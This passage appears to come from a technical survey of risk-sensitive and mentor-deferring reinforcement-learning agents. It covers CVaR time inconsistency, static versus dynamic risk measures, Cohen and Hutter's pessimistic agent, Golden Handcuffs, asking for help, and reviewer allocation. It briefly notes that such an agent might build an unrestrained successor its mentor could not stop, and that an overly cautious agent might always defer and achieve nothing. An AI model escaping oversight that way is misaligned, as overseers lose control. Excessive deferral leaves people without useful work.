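Applying CVaR at every step does not optimise the CVaR of the whole run. Suppose a run starts with a coin toss. Heads pays $100 and ends the run. After tails, the agent can take a certain $10 or a gamble that pays $0 or $60 with equal probability. The risk level α is 0.5, so CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes.

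| Choice after tails | CVaR of the whole run, before the toss | CVaR of what remains, after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Certain $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Gamble | $30 | $0 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers a plan to gamble if the coin lands tails. Tails is the worst half of the run, and within that half the gamble has a higher average than the certain $10. If the agent rescores the remaining choice after tails, it prefers the certain $10 and drops its plan. This reversal is called time inconsistency, and quantile preferences can also cause it.

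Many distributional agents, including most of those with an adjustable α, score the remaining return afresh at every step. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, point out that this generally optimises neither a static nor a dynamic risk measure, the two standard objectives. A static measure scores the total result of the run, as seen from the start. A dynamic measure works backwards from the last step, so each step's score depends on the scores of the steps that follow. According to Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, static measures are easy to interpret but can be inconsistent over time, while dynamic measures are consistent but can be hard to interpret.

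#### The static remedy

To optimise the CVaR of the whole run, the agent needs a target for its total earnings and a record of what it has earned so far. The target plays the same role for gains as the reserve in Farzaneh and Simeone's formula plays for losses. With the best target, the agent only has to minimise the average amount by which its total falls short. In the example, $60 is one of the best targets. After tails, taking the certain $10 would leave the agent $50 short, while gambling would leave it $30 short on average, so it gambles as planned.

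Moghimi and Ku extend this approach to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. Their algorithm uses the current forecast for the whole run to set a scoring function, finds the best policy for that function, updates the forecast and repeats. They prove that the score never falls from one round to the next. This is a weaker guarantee than the one for plain CVaR, which ensures reaching the best policy. In their experiments, the algorithm did better than both risk-neutral and earlier risk-sensitive agents. In *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, they report similar gains for a version that can also learn from recorded data.

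The drawback is that the agent's behaviour may look odd partway through. After tails, the agent acts as if α were 1, although its owner set it to 0.5. After heads, it has no reason to avoid wasting money as long as the total stays above the target. Giving some weight to the ordinary average fixes that. The effective risk level changes during the run depending on what has happened so far, whereas in ART-IQN it depends on how wide the forecast is.

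Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that working out these changing levels and passing them from step to step is an unreliable way to find the best policy, and that earlier claims of its optimality were wrong. Moghimi and Ku therefore use the levels only to explain a finished policy.

#### The dynamic remedy

A dynamic CVaR avoids the reversal. After tails, it scores taking the $10 at $10 and gambling at $0, so the agent plans to take the $10 and then takes it.

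The drawback of the dynamic measure is that caution can build up with every step. For the twenty independent gains, the dynamic CVaR is the sum of the separate CVaRs, about −$213 at α = 0.05, while the static CVaR of the total is about $108. A total of −$213 would be nine standard deviations below the average, so an agent using the dynamic measure turns down the gains to avoid a result that will practically never happen.

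Dynamic measures do make learning simpler. Delage uses expectiles, which are like averages except that errors in one direction count more. If bad surprises get a weight of 0.9 and good ones 0.1, an even chance of $0 or $60 scores $6. The agent can learn these scores one step at a time, by moving its estimate nine times as far after a bad surprise as after an equally large good one. In problems with a limited number of states and actions, the estimates settle on the right values if the agent tries every action often enough. But it may be hard to explain to an owner what a weight of 0.9 at every step implies for the whole run.

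### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

These scores all treat a loss as a number that later gains can offset. But some steps are irreversible, and an agent can't learn how dangerous they are by trying them. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealised agent that can hand any step to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe.

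The agent holds many world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards, and assigns a probability to each. At every step:

1. It takes the most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds β, the pessimism setting.
2. It scores each policy by its expected reward in the worst of these models, and picks the policy with the best score.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn.
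4. It hands over if the mentor would earn more than its own score plus a random margin, or if its own score is zero.

A higher β means more caution, so 1 − β plays a similar role to α. Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and they predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 for an untried action. All three predict 0.5 for a familiar action. At β = 0.8 the agent considers only the first two models and prefers the untried action. At β = 0.95 it considers all three and prefers the familiar one.

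Raising β also makes this agent more likely to ask. In the earlier example with a $40 fee, lowering α eventually made the agent stop asking, because it applied the same cautious score to acting and asking. Cohen and Hutter's agent judges itself by the worst case but judges the mentor by a random draw from its beliefs, so a higher β makes the mentor look better by comparison.

#### What the theorems promise

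Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's policy is among its mentor-models, and that actual rewards always stay above some small positive number. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it. Nobody has to define the event or even recognise it, as long as the mentor avoids it.

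The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model until the event has happened. If β is high enough to include it, any action that causes the event has a worst-case score of zero. The chance that the guarantee fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the agent's initial probability for the true world and c is the probability of the disaster model relative to that. If both were 0.001, keeping the chance below 1% would require 1 − β to be below one in a hundred million. Letting the mentor act for a long time first could make w much larger.

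#### Objections

The agent would need far too much computation to build, and Cohen and Hutter give no rate at which it catches up with the mentor. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the forum introduction to the paper, Cohen (posting as michaelcohen, 2020) also questions how useful the agent would be if β were high enough to be confident that it is safe. Rohin Shah comments on the post that such an agent might always defer. More generally, he doubts that a method that knows nothing about human values can both rule out every catastrophe and remain useful.

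The theorem also covers only actions that cause an event immediately. An action that causes the event after a delay counts as a different event, which may be harder for a program to recognise.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a large negative reward, −L, is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands over whenever the expected value of its best policy is −1 or lower. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to make it hand over, even if it would otherwise receive the maximum reward.

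The agent also hands over at random to learn from its mentors, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a rate at which the agent catches up with the best mentor. To rule out the agent being the first to cause an event, L has to double for every extra bit needed to describe that event.

This agent is not computable either, and it treats harmless novelty like dangerous novelty. If a good result requires doing something that is simple to describe but that no mentor has done, the agent may never achieve it. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor that lacks its restraint and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

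### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, which asks a mentor for help, uses a measure of similarity between situations instead of beliefs about whole worlds. Their central assumption, local generalization, is that advice carries over to similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, copying adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

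This assumption alone is not enough. In their counterexample, the situations fall into many small groups, and knowing the safe action in one group doesn't help the agent find it in the others. With a million rounds spread over 10,000 groups, two possible actions and L = 1, an agent that asks for help in very few of the groups picks the wrong action about half the time. Each wrong choice adds a risk of only 0.0025% on average, but the agent's chance of getting through all million rounds is about four in a million. A mentor who knows the right actions would face no risk.

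This is why their positive result also requires the mentor's policy to be simple enough to learn. A standard learning method then limits the number of rounds in which the agent would choose differently from the mentor, and the agent reduces the harm of each remaining mistake by asking the mentor in unfamiliar situations.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes every decision. Some older guarantees compare the two only in situations the agent has already reached, so an agent that has wrecked its vehicle can count as doing as well as possible from then on. Under the paper's stricter comparison, the agent's average shortfall in reward per step and the rate at which it asks for help both fall towards zero.

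The rate of asking can fall very slowly when it takes many dimensions to describe a situation. With n dimensions, the bound on questions over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 3% of the steps when n = 1 and 53% when n = 10. The paper describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of distance between situations. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

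Even with such a guarantee, an agent that does nearly as well as its mentor is not safe if the mentor would probably cause a catastrophe over a long run.

### When there are not enough reviewers

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, note that giving each AI system its own human supervisor may become impractical as the number of systems grows. They study an agent that has nobody to ask and can only abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy that works in familiar situations. Acting can bring unlimited losses but only limited gains. Liaw and Plaut show that an agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. Their algorithm acts only within a certain distance of familiar situations, and only where past results don't already show that acting is harmful. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm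 can safely find out where acting would be beneficial.

More often, reviewers are available but can't look at everything. The agent should then send them the cases where a review adds the most, so whether it defers a case depends on what else is waiting. Suppose a person can review three cases a day, and one case is the earlier example in which asking a knowledgeable helper added $140. If reviewing the other cases waiting on Monday would add $300, $90 and $40, this case is among the top three and gets a review. If the others on Tuesday would add $900, $500 and $400, it doesn't get one, even though its forecast is the same. A risk-neutral agent should then act alone, which earns $30 on average, while a more cautious one may abstain.

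A fixed threshold, such as ReDAct's, doesn't adjust to such changes, so an unusually difficult batch could produce far more requests than a human team could handle.

When cases arrive one at a time, the agent also has to consider what may come later. Suppose it has one review left today, and there is a 40% chance that a case worth $300 to review will arrive later. Saving the review is worth $120 on average, so the agent shouldn't use it on a case where it would add only $90.

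Reviewing more cases can reduce the total benefit if reviewers become less careful when they hurry. Suppose that in an hour a reviewer can achieve 95% of the possible benefit on six cases or 60% on twenty. If a perfect review would add $500 in each of six cases and $50 in each of the other fourteen, reviewing only the six $500 cases adds $2,850, while reviewing all twenty adds $2,220.

A single question to a reviewer can be much more valuable when several decisions depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose twenty orders depend on the same price list, and knowing whether it is current would add $15 to each. If the reviewer's time is worth $120 elsewhere, an agent that scores each order separately would never ask, even though one answer would settle the question for all twenty orders and add $300.
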